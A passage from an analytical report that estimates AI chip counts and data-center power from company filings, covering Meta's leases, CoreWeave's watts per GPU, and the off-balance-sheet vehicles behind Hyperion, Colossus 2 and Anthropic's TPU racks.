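| Buildings alone | $2.1 million | 20 years | 6.6 GW |
| Buildings with chips | $7.5 million | 15 years | 2.5 GW |
| Buildings with chips | $7.5 million | 5 years | 7.4 GW |

With a 15-year term, the estimate is 9.8 gigawatts (about twelve Abilene campuses) if the leases cover only buildings and 2.5 gigawatts (about three campuses) if they include chips. A 15-year lease on chips is unlikely because the landlord would have to replace them at least once. A five-year lease with chips gives 7.4 gigawatts, which is within the range for buildings alone. The estimate therefore depends as much on the lease term as on whether chips are included, and Meta discloses only that its terms range from more than one year to 30 years.

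Meta's leases are more likely to be for buildings than for servers, since its description mentions data centers, colocation and certain network infrastructure, but not servers. If they are for buildings, they could plausibly represent roughly 7 to 16 gigawatts, or more if the first terms are short. An analyst who assumes a 15-year term for a four-year lease will underestimate its megawatts by almost three-quarters.

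The conversion works better when a company gives a narrow range of lease lengths. At $2.0 million per megawatt-year over 19 years, the $68 billion of leases that Meta signed in July would provide about 1.8 gigawatts. Oracle's $260 billion, at the same price over 17 years, would provide about 7.6 gigawatts. For comparison, OpenAI and Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop 4.5 gigawatts of Stargate capacity beyond Abilene. The Oracle estimate is the right order of magnitude, but it could be too high if Oracle pays more than these landlords charge, for example because a site needs its own power plant.

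Confusing a site's total power with its IT power can add another error of a quarter or more. Some companies quote the total the site can draw from the grid, which includes cooling and other building loads. Dividing rent by that figure understates the price per megawatt of IT power, and applying that price to another company's leases then overstates their IT capacity.

### Why megawatts do not give a chip count or a date

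If Meta's leases do cover 9.8 gigawatts, the halls could hold about 4.7 million GB200s, or 11.8 million H100e. But by the time many of these halls open, Meta will be buying newer chips. If each of the next two generations raised compute per kilowatt by 75%, as the GB200 did, the same 9.8 gigawatts would support about 36 million H100e. Both figures assume that Meta fills every hall with AI chips, although it also needs ordinary servers for its social networks.

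Timing is just as uncertain, because at the end of June Meta expected its leases to start between late 2026 and 2036 and did not say how much would start each year. If the leases started evenly over that period, they would add about one gigawatt a year. The starts probably won't be that even, since the $68 billion of leases signed in July is due to start in 2027 and 2028.

A lease's start date refers to the building, and may come well before the chips start work. Sean describes a typical handover as a finished hall with working power and cooling. A tenant that receives the building empty, as at Shackelford County, then has to install, connect and test the racks. A shortage of chips at that stage could leave the hall partly empty for months.

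Commenced leases are a useful check on other estimates because a company cannot run more chips than its owned and leased buildings can power. If an estimate based on Nvidia's sales implied that a company's chips needed two gigawatts, but the company had only one gigawatt of working data-center capacity, the remaining chips would have to be in storage, in transit or in someone else's data center.

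### The same hall in several filings

Adding up the leases of many companies can count the same data center more than once. For example, TeraWulf reports 168 megawatts of contracted capacity at its Abernathy campus. The tenant is Fluidstack, a cloud company that builds AI clusters for other developers. Fluidstack owes the rent, and one of its customers may in turn have promised to pay for the compute. Google also supports Fluidstack's lease obligations. All of these commitments relate to the same 168 megawatts.

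At the end of September 2026, Alphabet was guaranteeing $48.0 billion of other companies' data-center leases, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, and had promised to guarantee another $27.7 billion (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). If a tenant defaults, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the data halls. Until then, the tenant uses them, so adding the $48.0 billion to Alphabet's own uncommenced leases would overstate its planned capacity by more than a third.

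Cloud contracts between two hyperscalers, or between a hyperscaler and a neocloud, cause the same problem. If Meta rents compute from a cloud company, Meta reports the payments among its contractual commitments, while the cloud company may report a lease on the building that houses the chips.

An analyst can estimate how much capacity exists by counting only the leases between landlords and their direct tenants, leaving out subleases, guarantees and cloud contracts. To estimate how much compute a particular developer can use, the analyst has to start instead with the developer's cloud contracts and subtract any compute it rents out to others. Both counts are valid, but adding them together would count some capacity twice.

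### Delays and cancellations

A data center under a signed lease may still open late, or the original tenant may not use it. BTW Media reports that some of Microsoft's $329.1 billion still depends on contractual conditions. TeraWulf's tenant at Abernathy has options to shorten its 25-year term. Oracle pulled back from an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft and Meta were then reportedly in talks to take capacity at the campus. When one large tenant replaces another, the estimates for both companies change, even if the industry's total capacity does not.

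Companies do not publish the figures needed to follow these changes directly. The total for uncommenced leases changes between two quarters according to this sum:

change in total = new leases − leases that started − cancellations ± revisions

Meta's total for leases that had not yet started rose by $76.7 billion between June and September 2026. The July leases account for about $68 billion of that, so everything else added a net of about $8.7 billion. Meta could have signed $9 billion of other leases while none of its older leases started, or signed $30 billion while $21 billion of older leases started or fell through. The second case would add far more working capacity if most of those older leases had started, but the two look the same in the footnote.

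Start dates are also ambiguous. In November 2025, Oracle expected the leases that had not yet started to do so by its 2028 fiscal year. By May 2026, the latest date was fiscal 2029, although the total for such leases had grown by only 5%. New leases with later dates may have replaced ones that had started, or some landlords may have been running late. Microsoft's latest start date moved from fiscal 2031 to fiscal 2033 in the year to June 2026, then to fiscal 2034 by September. New leases are the more likely reason for Microsoft's change, because its total more than tripled in the year to June.

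An analyst can learn somewhat more by comparing the footnote with the balance sheet. The accounts usually state the value of right-of-use assets added during the period, and growth in those assets is evidence that landlords are handing over buildings. If the uncommenced total fell but few lease assets were added, cancellations or revisions are a more likely explanation.

### Planned capacity years ahead

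Leases show a company's plans earlier than any of the other financial records. Nvidia's revenue and the buyers' capex mostly record chips that have arrived or will arrive soon. Meta took only weeks to disclose the leases it signed in July 2026, the first of which will not start until 2027. The sequence is even clearer at Oracle, which buys much of its computing equipment around the time a landlord delivers the building. Its uncommenced leases can therefore point to capex that is still a year or more away.

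The direction of change in a company's total is more reliable than any megawatt figure calculated from it. Microsoft's total more than doubled between December 2025 and June 2026, and Meta's more than tripled between December and September. Even if the assumed rent or term is far off, there is little doubt that both companies plan much more capacity for the late 2020s, unless they have just switched from owning buildings to leasing them.

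Oracle's total for leases that had not yet started grew by only $12 billion between November 2025 and May 2026. Some leases started in that period, so Oracle must have signed others to replace them, but the large increase in its commitments came earlier in 2025. The slowdown fits Oracle's reported pullback at Abilene. If the total stays near $260 billion while existing leases start, Oracle will still open a great deal of capacity over the next few years, but its plans for later years will no longer be growing much faster than its current construction.

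## Neocloud filings that disclose chips and power

A neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, so its accounts contain much less unrelated spending than Microsoft's or Amazon's. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has published its GPU count and its power in megawatts for the same dates. An analyst can use these figures to calculate how much power a GPU needs in a working data center, and then estimate the GPU counts of companies that disclose only their power, such as OpenAI.

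### Why neoclouds disclose more

Neoclouds depend on outside money. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) contrasts them with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which pay for data centers out of operating cash. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave generated $3.1 billion from operations that year, helped by a $4.2 billion rise in customers' advance payments, but paid $10.3 billion for property and equipment. The lenders and shareholders who cover such a gap want to know how much capacity is running and who has agreed to pay for it.

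All of CoreWeave's GPUs are Nvidia's because its customers' contracts require them, so analysts don't have to divide its spending between Nvidia chips and cheaper in-house ones, as they would for Google or Amazon.

CoreWeave's March 2025 S-1 gave GPU counts through the end of 2024, but its quarterly updates for 2025 gave only power. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had over 850 megawatts of active power in 43 data centers and about 3.1 gigawatts under contract. Most of the contracted power was for future use, so treating all of it as running would overstate the fleet more than threefold.

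### Watts per GPU

The table combines CoreWeave's disclosures with Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025.

| Year-end | GPUs | Active power | Average power per GPU | Who counted the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 W | CoreWeave |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 W | CoreWeave |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 W | CoreWeave |
| 2025 | 497,000 | 850 MW | 1,710 W | Epoch AI |

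The averages mix old and new chips. In 2022, CoreWeave had many small graphics cards, which is why its average was so low. Epoch AI therefore looked at what CoreWeave added during 2024:

(360 − 70) megawatts ÷ (250,000 − 53,000) GPUs = 1,472 watts per GPU

Nearly all of those GPUs were Hoppers, either H100s or H200s. Blackwells made up little of Nvidia's sales that year, and CoreWeave didn't deploy them until early 2025. A Hopper is rated at 700 watts, so the chip accounts for about 48% of the total. The rest goes to processors, memory, networking and other equipment.

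Epoch AI separately calculated the power needed per H100 from hardware specifications. An H100's share of its server's power draw is 1,275 watts, and adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 1,454 watts, 1% less than the CoreWeave figure.

The 2023 figures also fit if CoreWeave retired half of its 2022 chips, as Epoch AI assumes. That would have freed about 5 megawatts and left room for 65 megawatts of new Hoppers, or 44,200 chips at 1,472 watts each. Adding the 8,500 remaining older chips gives 52,700, compared with the 53,000 that CoreWeave disclosed.

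This assumes that "active power" means IT power, which CoreWeave's numbers support. If the 1,472 watts also covered cooling and other building loads, and those added 20% to the computing load, only 1,227 watts would remain for computing, which is less than the server alone draws.

The figure also assumes that CoreWeave retired no chips in 2024. If it scrapped its remaining 8,500 older chips that year, it must have added 205,500 Hoppers in about 295 megawatts, or 1,436 watts each. Rounding matters slightly more, because if each power figure could be off by 5 megawatts, the result could be anywhere from 1,421 to 1,523 watts. An analyst can therefore trust the watts per Hopper to within a few percent, which is unusually precise for an estimate of this kind.

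### From 850 megawatts to 497,000 GPUs

CoreWeave added 60, 50, 120 and 260 megawatts of active power in the four quarters of 2025. Its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) confirms the 120 megawatts added in the third quarter, which brought the total to about 590 megawatts.

To turn megawatts into GPUs, Epoch AI had to guess which chips CoreWeave installed, so it assumed the same mix that Nvidia was selling outside China, with a delay for installation. It put the power per GPU at 1,472 watts for Hoppers, 2,080 for B200s and 2,258 for B300s. The B200 and B300 are two versions of Blackwell, and the GB200 and GB300 racks contain them. A Hopper and a B200 together need 3,552 watts, so if Nvidia sold equal numbers of the two, 100 megawatts would power about 28,000 of each.

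The delay between acquiring and installing chips matters because the mix of chips Nvidia sold was changing quickly. Epoch AI used a median lag of one quarter for the first half of 2025, 0.8 quarters for the third quarter and 0.4 quarters (about five weeks) for the fourth, because CoreWeave was installing chips faster as the year went on. CoreWeave had said that it deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to the data centers. Storing chips would also have been expensive, since the 260 megawatts added in the fourth quarter power roughly 125,000 GPUs, which would cost about $5 billion at $40,000 each.

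The result is about 247,000 GPUs added in 2025, for a total of 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e. These figures imply that about a quarter of the GPUs added were still Hoppers.

### A narrow confidence interval

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for CoreWeave's fleet is 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, only about 3% either side of the central estimate. The interval allows for errors in the figures for Nvidia's sales by chip type, the installation lag and the power each Blackwell needs, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave bought a different mix of chips than Nvidia's other customers did.

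That is a real possibility, because CoreWeave competes by offering new chips early. If it had filled all 490 megawatts added in 2025 with B200s, it would have installed 236,000 of them and its fleet would be about 845,000 H100e, which is outside the interval. If Hoppers had used half of the new power, the fleet would be about 713,000 H100e, which is also outside the interval.

Epoch AI used a similar method for OpenAI, which disclosed 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It estimated 1.74 million H100e, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, or more than a quarter either way. That interval allows for rounding, possible errors in the disclosed power and a 10% chance that the figure isn't IT power. CoreWeave's disclosures are better evidence than OpenAI's, so its interval should be narrower, but 10% either way would be easier to defend than 3%.

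### Checks against revenue and Abilene

Epoch AI checked its count by predicting CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. It assumed that Hoppers rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, that customers pay for 80% of the hours, and that new chips start work evenly through each quarter. The prediction was $4.93 billion, 4% below the actual $5.1 billion.

This is a good test of the assumed prices but a weak test of how many chips CoreWeave added. The 250,000 GPUs it already had at the start of the year account for $3.5 billion of the predicted revenue, or 71%. The chips added in the fourth quarter took up more than half of the year's new power, but they ran for only about six weeks on average and brought in perhaps $330 million. A 20% error in Epoch AI's count of those chips would change the predicted revenue by only about 1%.

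The 80% is also hard to interpret. Most CoreWeave customers sign take-or-pay contracts, so they pay for capacity whether or not they use it. A Hopper rented for every hour of the year at $1.60 would bring in the same revenue as one rented for 80% of the hours at $2.

Epoch AI's other check uses the Stargate campus in Abilene, for which it reports 590 megawatts of IT power and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026. That is 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would support 734,000 H100e, 6% below the estimate.

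The 6% match seems to depend on a mistake, because the 590 megawatts probably include cooling. Each building at Abilene has 103 megawatts of IT power for 50,000 GB200s, so 510,000 H100e would fill about four buildings and need only about 412 megawatts. That would give nearly 1,240 H100e per megawatt, or 1.05 million H100e for CoreWeave. CoreWeave's total should be well below that, because more than half of its GPUs are Hoppers, which provide only about 680 H100e per megawatt. Its estimated 919 per megawatt is between the two ratios, as expected, but this is a much weaker check than a 6% match.

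### The 79,000 GPUs in inventory

CoreWeave probably also had GPUs waiting for power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated how many from CoreWeave's plan to add about 850 megawatts in 2026. The company expected to spend 17 to 23% of the year's capex in the first quarter, so Epoch AI assumed it would add the same share of the capacity, or 145 to 200 megawatts, in that quarter. With a five-week lag between buying GPUs and powering them, CoreWeave would already have bought about 40% of the GPUs for that capacity by the end of 2025.

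Epoch AI puts this inventory at 79,000 GPUs and CoreWeave's total at about 520,000, or 852,000 H100e. But the components of that total (249,000 from 2023 and 2024, 247,000 from 2025 and the 79,000 in inventory) add up to 575,000 GPUs.

The likely explanation is that 79,000 is the number of GPUs for the whole first quarter. The midpoint of 145 to 200 megawatts would hold about 79,000 Blackwells, and 40% of that is about 32,000. Adding 32,000 to the deployed fleet gives 528,000, within Epoch AI's interval of 507,000 to 534,000. The published total therefore looks closer than the published inventory to what the method should produce. Epoch AI's changelog, up to May 2026, lists a correction to Oracle's chips and the addition of smuggled chips, but no correction to this sum.

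The balance sheet doesn't rule out the larger inventory. Net property and equipment rose by $18.6 billion in 2025, and adding back roughly $2.4 billion of depreciation gives about $21 billion of new assets. At $50,000 each, the 247,000 deployed GPUs would account for at most $12.4 billion of that, and another 79,000 would cost $4 billion. That would leave almost $5 billion for buildings, power equipment and other items.

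### Whose work runs on the chips

When CoreWeave filed its S-1, *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO* (Garfinkle, 2025) reported that one customer had provided more than half of the company's $1.9 billion revenue. That customer, Microsoft, accounted for 62% of revenue in 2024 and 67% in 2025, according to CoreWeave's annual report. Epoch AI gives 72% for 2025, but the annual report is the better source.

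Microsoft's 67% share of CoreWeave's revenue is about $3.4 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, that would pay for about 245,000 Hoppers for the whole year, nearly as many GPUs as CoreWeave owned when the year began. Microsoft could have used them for its own products or passed the capacity on to a customer such as OpenAI, which rents much of its compute from Microsoft. CoreWeave's revenue figures show which customer pays for the chips, but that customer may not be the developer running work on them.

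Changes in these percentages can show when a large contract starts. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's top two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, made up 45% and 20% of about $2 billion in revenue. No other customer reached 10%, so Meta, which had signed a contract worth about $2.3 billion a year, was paying at most $800 million a year. Most of Meta's contracted capacity had probably not started.

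Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* credits these chips to CoreWeave, but an estimate of the compute available to Microsoft should also include them. If Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's chips matched its share of CoreWeave's revenue, adding the two companies' estimates together would double-count 350,000 H100e at a 45% share, or 520,000 at 67%.

The same chips can appear on two balance sheets. CoreWeave has to decide whether each customer contract is a cloud service or a lease of equipment, and its auditor, Deloitte, singled out this judgment as especially difficult. If the contract is an operating lease, CoreWeave and the customer both record an asset for the chips. If the lease counts as a sale, as some do, CoreWeave would remove the chips from its books.

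### Borrowing against chips

CoreWeave pays for most of its equipment with loans secured by specific assets and the customer contracts that will pay for them. Typically, a subsidiary buys the chips and takes out the loan. The customer's payments first cover operating costs, administrative fees and the scheduled loan payments. CoreWeave can use the rest for other purposes if the subsidiary has met the lender's conditions.

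CoreWeave consolidates all its majority-owned subsidiaries, so its accounts include their chips and debts. Adding a subsidiary's chips to CoreWeave's reported total would therefore count them twice. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave and its subsidiaries had $30.6 billion of net property and equipment and $21.4 billion of debt.

CoreWeave and a developer jointly own a company that is building a data-center campus. CoreWeave must consolidate this joint venture if it directs the activities that most affect the venture's results and has a significant share of the venture's gains or losses. Deloitte listed this decision, too, as one of the hardest in the audit.

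CoreWeave's cash capex also understates what it added in 2025. The company paid $10.3 billion in cash for property and equipment, but another $11.2 billion of additions were still unpaid or financed by equipment manufacturers. Dividing the cash figure by 247,000 GPUs gives about $42,000 each, but that price is plausible only by coincidence, because the cash covered about half of the additions.

Borrowing has since become more expensive for CoreWeave, whose net interest expense was $846 million in the third quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, 2026). *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quoted an analyst who called the company "a structurally challenged business". Customers are now providing more of the money. They advanced $2.1 billion in that quarter, more than CoreWeave's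 operating cash flow.

### CoreWeave in 2026

CoreWeave's active power grew by nearly 500 megawatts in three months to reach 1.5 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*. That implies slightly more than 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March and a first-quarter increase of a little over 150 megawatts, within the range Epoch AI had assumed.

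If CoreWeave filled the 650 megawatts it added in the first half of 2026 with Blackwells at about 2,170 watts each, it installed about 300,000 of them. That would bring its midyear fleet to about 800,000 GPUs. In computing power, the fleet would equal about 1.5 million H100s, nearly twice as much as six months earlier.

Revenue is a better test of this estimate than it was in 2025, because most of the fleet is now newer than CoreWeave's last published count. At the same Epoch AI prices, the fleet should have earned about $2.2 billion in the first quarter and $3.0 billion in the second, but CoreWeave's revenue was about $2.0 billion and $2.58 billion. The midyear fleet alone should have earned about $3.7 billion in the third quarter, and actual revenue was $3.66 billion.

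The most likely reason for the pattern is that much of the new capacity arrived late in the second quarter or took some weeks to start earning revenue. The third-quarter match is probably too good, since the count excludes any chips CoreWeave added after June. But an error of a third in the count should show up in these figures, unless rental prices had also changed a lot.

CoreWeave now plans $37–39 billion of capex for 2026, up from the $30–35 billion it expected early in the year, perhaps partly because components cost more.

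### Nebius, IREN and Crusoe

CoreWeave is unusual even among neoclouds. It has cited an outside estimate that it was larger than the next 15 US and European neoclouds combined. Smaller companies may pay more for chips and install them more slowly.

Nebius, also publicly traded, gives investors power figures, but its chip count can be estimated more directly from its contracts. In 2025, Meta agreed to pay it $3 billion over five years, or $600 million a year. At the $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's cloud contracts, that would rent 46,000 to 57,000 H100e. This estimate covers only one customer, and Nebius may not have delivered all the capacity yet.

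IREN, a bitcoin miner that also rents out GPUs, has disclosed both the cost of a large order and the power available for it. In November 2025, it announced a $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing on GB300s. It said it would buy the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion and install them in halls with 200 megawatts of IT power. At the GB200 price of $50,000 per GPU, $5.8 billion would buy 116,000 GPUs, but the halls can power only about 89,000 at 2,258 watts each. The equipment therefore probably cost at least $65,000 per GPU, and an analyst who used the GB200 price would overestimate the order by about 30%.

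Crusoe, which is privately held, discloses much less about its own chips. The GPU numbers it has announced for Abilene are for Oracle's chips. Crusoe also runs a cloud business, but Epoch AI found that information on the capacity Crusoe wholly owns is "not easily available". Its chips are therefore in the quarter of Nvidia's compute for which Epoch AI lists no owner.

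## Special-purpose vehicles and chips on someone else's books

CoreWeave's accounts include its borrowing subsidiaries, but many of the largest AI projects use special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) that the main user leaves out of its accounts. An SPV is a separate legal entity that owns and finances particular assets. It typically borrows from investors, buys a campus or a batch of chips, and leases it to the user. Some of these SPVs hardly affect a chip count, while others keep hundreds of thousands of chips out of the user's capex.

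### The consolidation test

A company that controls another entity must consolidate it, which means adding the entity's assets and debts to its own. Control of an ordinary business usually means holding a majority of the votes. Votes are a poor guide to who controls an SPV, because lenders supply most of the money and contracts settle most decisions before the entity starts operating.

US accounting rules have a separate test for variable interest entities, or VIEs. An entity is a VIE if its owners have invested too little for it to finance itself without other support, or if they lack the usual powers and risks of owners. Most SPVs are VIEs. The one that buys TPUs for Anthropic reportedly has about $800 million of equity and $34.5 billion of debt, so its owners supplied just over 2% of the money.

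Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, traces the test to the accounting standard ASC 810. A company must consolidate a VIE if it meets both of these conditions:

- it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance;
- it must absorb losses, or can receive benefits, that could be significant to the VIE.

Accountants call this company the primary beneficiary. Lenders, guarantors and others with an interest in the VIE only have to describe that interest in their footnotes.

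Equinix, a data-center operator, does not consolidate joint ventures on which it could lose up to $1.555 billion, and Hudson Labs excerpts its reasoning. Equinix manages the ventures for a fee, but decisions about construction, operations, sales and financing generally need its partners' consent too, so it lacks the power that the consolidation test requires.

A small ownership share helps keep a vehicle out of the user's accounts. Ownership percentage alone does not determine who consolidates a variable interest entity (VIE), but a partner with 80% can hold most of the decision rights. The company with 20% then usually records its stake as a single investment, without listing the vehicle's buildings or debts.

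A short lease keeps later rent out of the tenant's liabilities. It also helps the tenant argue against consolidation, because the owner has to decide what to do with the building if the tenant leaves, and this supports the argument that the owner makes the most important decisions.

A short lease often comes with a residual value guarantee, which exposes the tenant to losses but doesn't give it power over the vehicle that owns the building. The tenant can therefore bear much of the building's risk without having to consolidate the vehicle.

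### Buildings and chips

If a vehicle owns only the building, the tenant still buys the chips, includes them in capex and depreciates them. The vehicle removes building costs from the tenant's capex, so chips become a slightly larger share of what is left. Suppose Meta, with capex of $140 billion a year, moved $27 billion of construction into a vehicle over four years. If accelerators were a third of capex before the move, their share would rise to 35%.

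If the vehicle owns the chips, they may not appear in the user's capex at all. The chip vendor still records the sale. The user may also record most of the chips' value on its balance sheet when they arrive, as a right-of-use asset. A five-year lease covers at least 83% of a five- or six-year useful life, so it would normally count as a finance lease. The chips may therefore be on the user's balance sheet even when the vehicle's debt is correctly described as "off balance sheet".

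When it is unclear whether a vehicle owns chips or buildings, the rent can help distinguish them. In the earlier example, a five-year lease on $400 million of chips cost $95 million a year, or 24% of their price. Buildings last longer, so their yearly rent is a smaller share of their cost. Hut 8's River Bend lease averages $467 million a year. Hut 8 expected to borrow up to 85% of the project's cost, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the debt at $3.25 billion. That implies the site cost at least $3.8 billion, so the yearly rent is at most 12% of the cost.

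The next table sets out the parties to three large vehicles.

| | Hyperion venture | Valor leases | AI XPV Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Data-center campus in Louisiana | Nvidia GPUs for Colossus 2 | Google TPU racks |
| Legal owner | Venture owned 80% by Blue Owl's side, 20% by Meta | Valor | AI XPV Platform, sponsored by Apollo |
| Who provides the money | Investors in Blue Owl's vehicle, and Meta | Valor and its backers | Funds managed by Apollo, with Blackstone and banks |
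| Guarantor | Meta, for the buildings' value | SpaceX or a subsidiary, for the rent | Broadcom, for most of the debt |
| Lessee | Meta | Subsidiary of xAI | Anthropic |
| User | Meta, with chips it buys itself | xAI, and possibly Anthropic | Anthropic |

### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta set up the Hyperion venture with Blue Owl in October 2025. Blue Owl's vehicle, Beignet Investor, raised over $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity, according to a press report that invest24 reproduced. Meta's filings put the development cost at about $27 billion, with each partner paying its share. Blue Owl's 80% share would be $21.6 billion, about $8 billion less than its vehicle raised. Interest probably explains part of the difference, because Meta's leases do not start until 2029. An analyst who treated all the money raised as construction spending would overestimate the size of the campus.

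Meta's residual value guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, although the first lease term is only four years. The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta left when the guaranteed value was $20 billion and the buildings were worth $14 billion, for example, it could owe the $6 billion difference. In its annual report for 2025, quoted by Moody's, Meta judged such payments not probable and recorded no liability.

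A guarantee this large exposes Meta to much of the loss if the campus falls in value, so Meta seems to meet the second condition of the consolidation test. Its conclusion that it is not the primary beneficiary must then depend mainly on who has power over the venture. Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026) reported that Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, had marked this judgment as a key audit matter, and described the marking as a warning. That description is too strong, because auditors use this label (in the United States, "critical audit matter") for judgments that were especially hard to audit, and it does not mean that they found an error.

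The dispute matters little for counting chips, because even if Meta consolidated the whole venture, its balance sheet would gain buildings and debt but no chips. Meta's rent for the first term is $12.3 billion, an average of $3.1 billion a year, or 11% of the development cost, which is consistent with a lease of buildings alone. At the starting rent estimated earlier for smaller landlords, $1.54 million per megawatt-year, rising 3% a year, the same money would lease about 1.9 gigawatts of IT power. Filling that capacity with GB200s would take about 900,000 chips costing $45 billion, all of which would go through Meta's own capex. Meta will presumably install newer chips by 2029, and its unusual lease may not follow other landlords' prices.

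### Valor and Colossus 2

The investment firm Valor Equity Partners leases GPUs to a subsidiary of xAI. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on the board of SpaceX, which must disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three leases, with total payments of $6.99 billion, $6.63 billion and $6.59 billion. It describes the assets only as computing and related equipment, and does not give the chip model, the number of chips or their location. SpaceX might have disclosed even less about these leases if Gracias had not been a director.

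Some of these GPUs stayed on SpaceX's books even though Valor owns them. The SpaceX S-1 describes about $9 billion of obligations as "failed sale-leaseback transactions", in a passage quoted in the online discussion *SpaceX S-1*. SpaceX accounted for its November 2025 deal the same way, which left the equipment on its books. "Failed" means only that the transaction does not count as a sale for accounting purposes. To count as one, it must give the buyer control of the equipment, which it normally does not do if the seller leases the equipment back for most of its life.

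JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall* reported that the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had required this treatment. That may be true, but SpaceX's management is responsible for the company's accounts.

The debt gives a rough estimate of the number of GPUs. The Information's *SpaceX debt grew from $14B in 2024 to $23B in 2025* linked part of the increase to a $4.5 billion Valor lease. SpaceX's subsidiaries also paid Valor $885 million in 2025. The first lease financed between $4.5 billion and $5.4 billion of equipment, depending on how much of those payments reduced the debt. At $50,000 per GPU, that is 90,000 to 108,000 GB200s, close to the 110,000 that Colossus 2 had from October 2025.

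If the other two leases have the same ratio of equipment cost to payments, all three financed $13.0–15.6 billion of equipment, or roughly 260,000 to 310,000 GPUs at $50,000 each. The $9 billion in the S-1 would fit the first two leases, with the third starting later. Dividing the $20.2 billion of total payments by $50,000 would give 404,000 GPUs, which is too high because the payments include interest. All of these counts would be lower if the leases cover newer chips, which cost more.

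SpaceX now rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, so a GPU there could legally belong to Valor, appear among SpaceX's assets and run Anthropic's work. Adding up what Valor owns, what SpaceX records and what Anthropic uses would count that GPU three times.

### The vehicle that buys Anthropic's TPUs

AI XPV Platform buys more than a gigawatt of TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the vehicle's $34.5 billion of debt, and the racks serve as collateral. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive. Epoch AI expects the lenders to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Counting the full $34.5 billion at that date would overstate the delivered racks by more than 40%.

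Investors hold three classes of debt. The vehicle repays the $6 billion A1 and $24 billion A2 classes first, and Broadcom supports both. Broadcom does not support the remaining $4.5 billion, class B, which pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on A2. Some investors were therefore willing to rely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of used TPUs in return for a higher interest rate.

Broadcom supports $30 billion of debt but disclosed a maximum exposure of $29 billion. The most likely reason is that its exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays, and Anthropic should have paid off part of the debt before the last racks arrive.

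The vehicle's size in dollars doesn't give a reliable chip count, because the price per chip is uncertain and "more than a gigawatt" could describe fleets of very different sizes. At about 1,700 watts per chip, one gigawatt would power roughly 590,000 TPUs, which would make the price about $58,000 each, including the rack. At $35,000 each, one possible price for Anthropic's earlier $21 billion of orders from Broadcom, the same debt would buy almost a million TPUs, which would need 1.7 gigawatts.

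Anthropic's capex is even less useful. According to Global Data Center Hub, the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, which would buy fewer than 10,000 GPUs at $50,000 each. Broadcom arranged the TPU financing only in June, so few of the racks could have arrived in that period. As the racks arrive, they should appear among Anthropic's right-of-use assets in later accounts. If the rent fully repays the debt, the lease liability would roughly equal the vehicle's borrowing for those racks.

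That would be true even if Anthropic does not consolidate the vehicle. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* relayed reports that the parties intended the financing to be off balance sheet. Outsiders will have to wait for an auditor's view on consolidation, if the auditor singles it out at all. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains that critical audit matters first appear with a company's first annual report after it goes public, not in its S-1.

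### Broadcom's $42 billion of notes

Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, separately from its support for AI XPV Platform. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reported that the loans could finance about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year commitment to lease TPU capacity. Anthropic would borrow by issuing convertible notes, and it did not expect to issue any before its IPO.

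*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes cover quarterly equipment fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom. Anthropic gives Broadcom the notes instead of paying rent in cash, and receives no cash for them. An analyst who estimated the leased fleet from cash rent would miss the chips covered by the notes, and one who added the $42 billion to the $125.2 billion would count the same chips twice.

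The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a contract breach. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so at 9%, $10 billion of notes would grow to about $12 billion in two years even with no new chips.

AI XPV Platform's financing can be used to estimate how much compute the lease commitment covers. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% interest takes roughly $8.2 billion a year, for a little over one gigawatt. At that price, $125.2 billion over five years would pay for at least three gigawatts, which is consistent with the 3.5 gigawatts in Broadcom's April filing for the TPU compute it will supply to Anthropic. These figures may not be independent of the vehicle, however, because the June deal moved some of Broadcom's existing purchase and lease agreements to the investors. The $125.2 billion could therefore include racks that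 AI XPV Platform now owns.

The contracts include a price for each pod of chips, which would allow a direct count, but Anthropic redacted it under a rule that lets companies withhold confidential details they consider immaterial.

### Which filings include the chips

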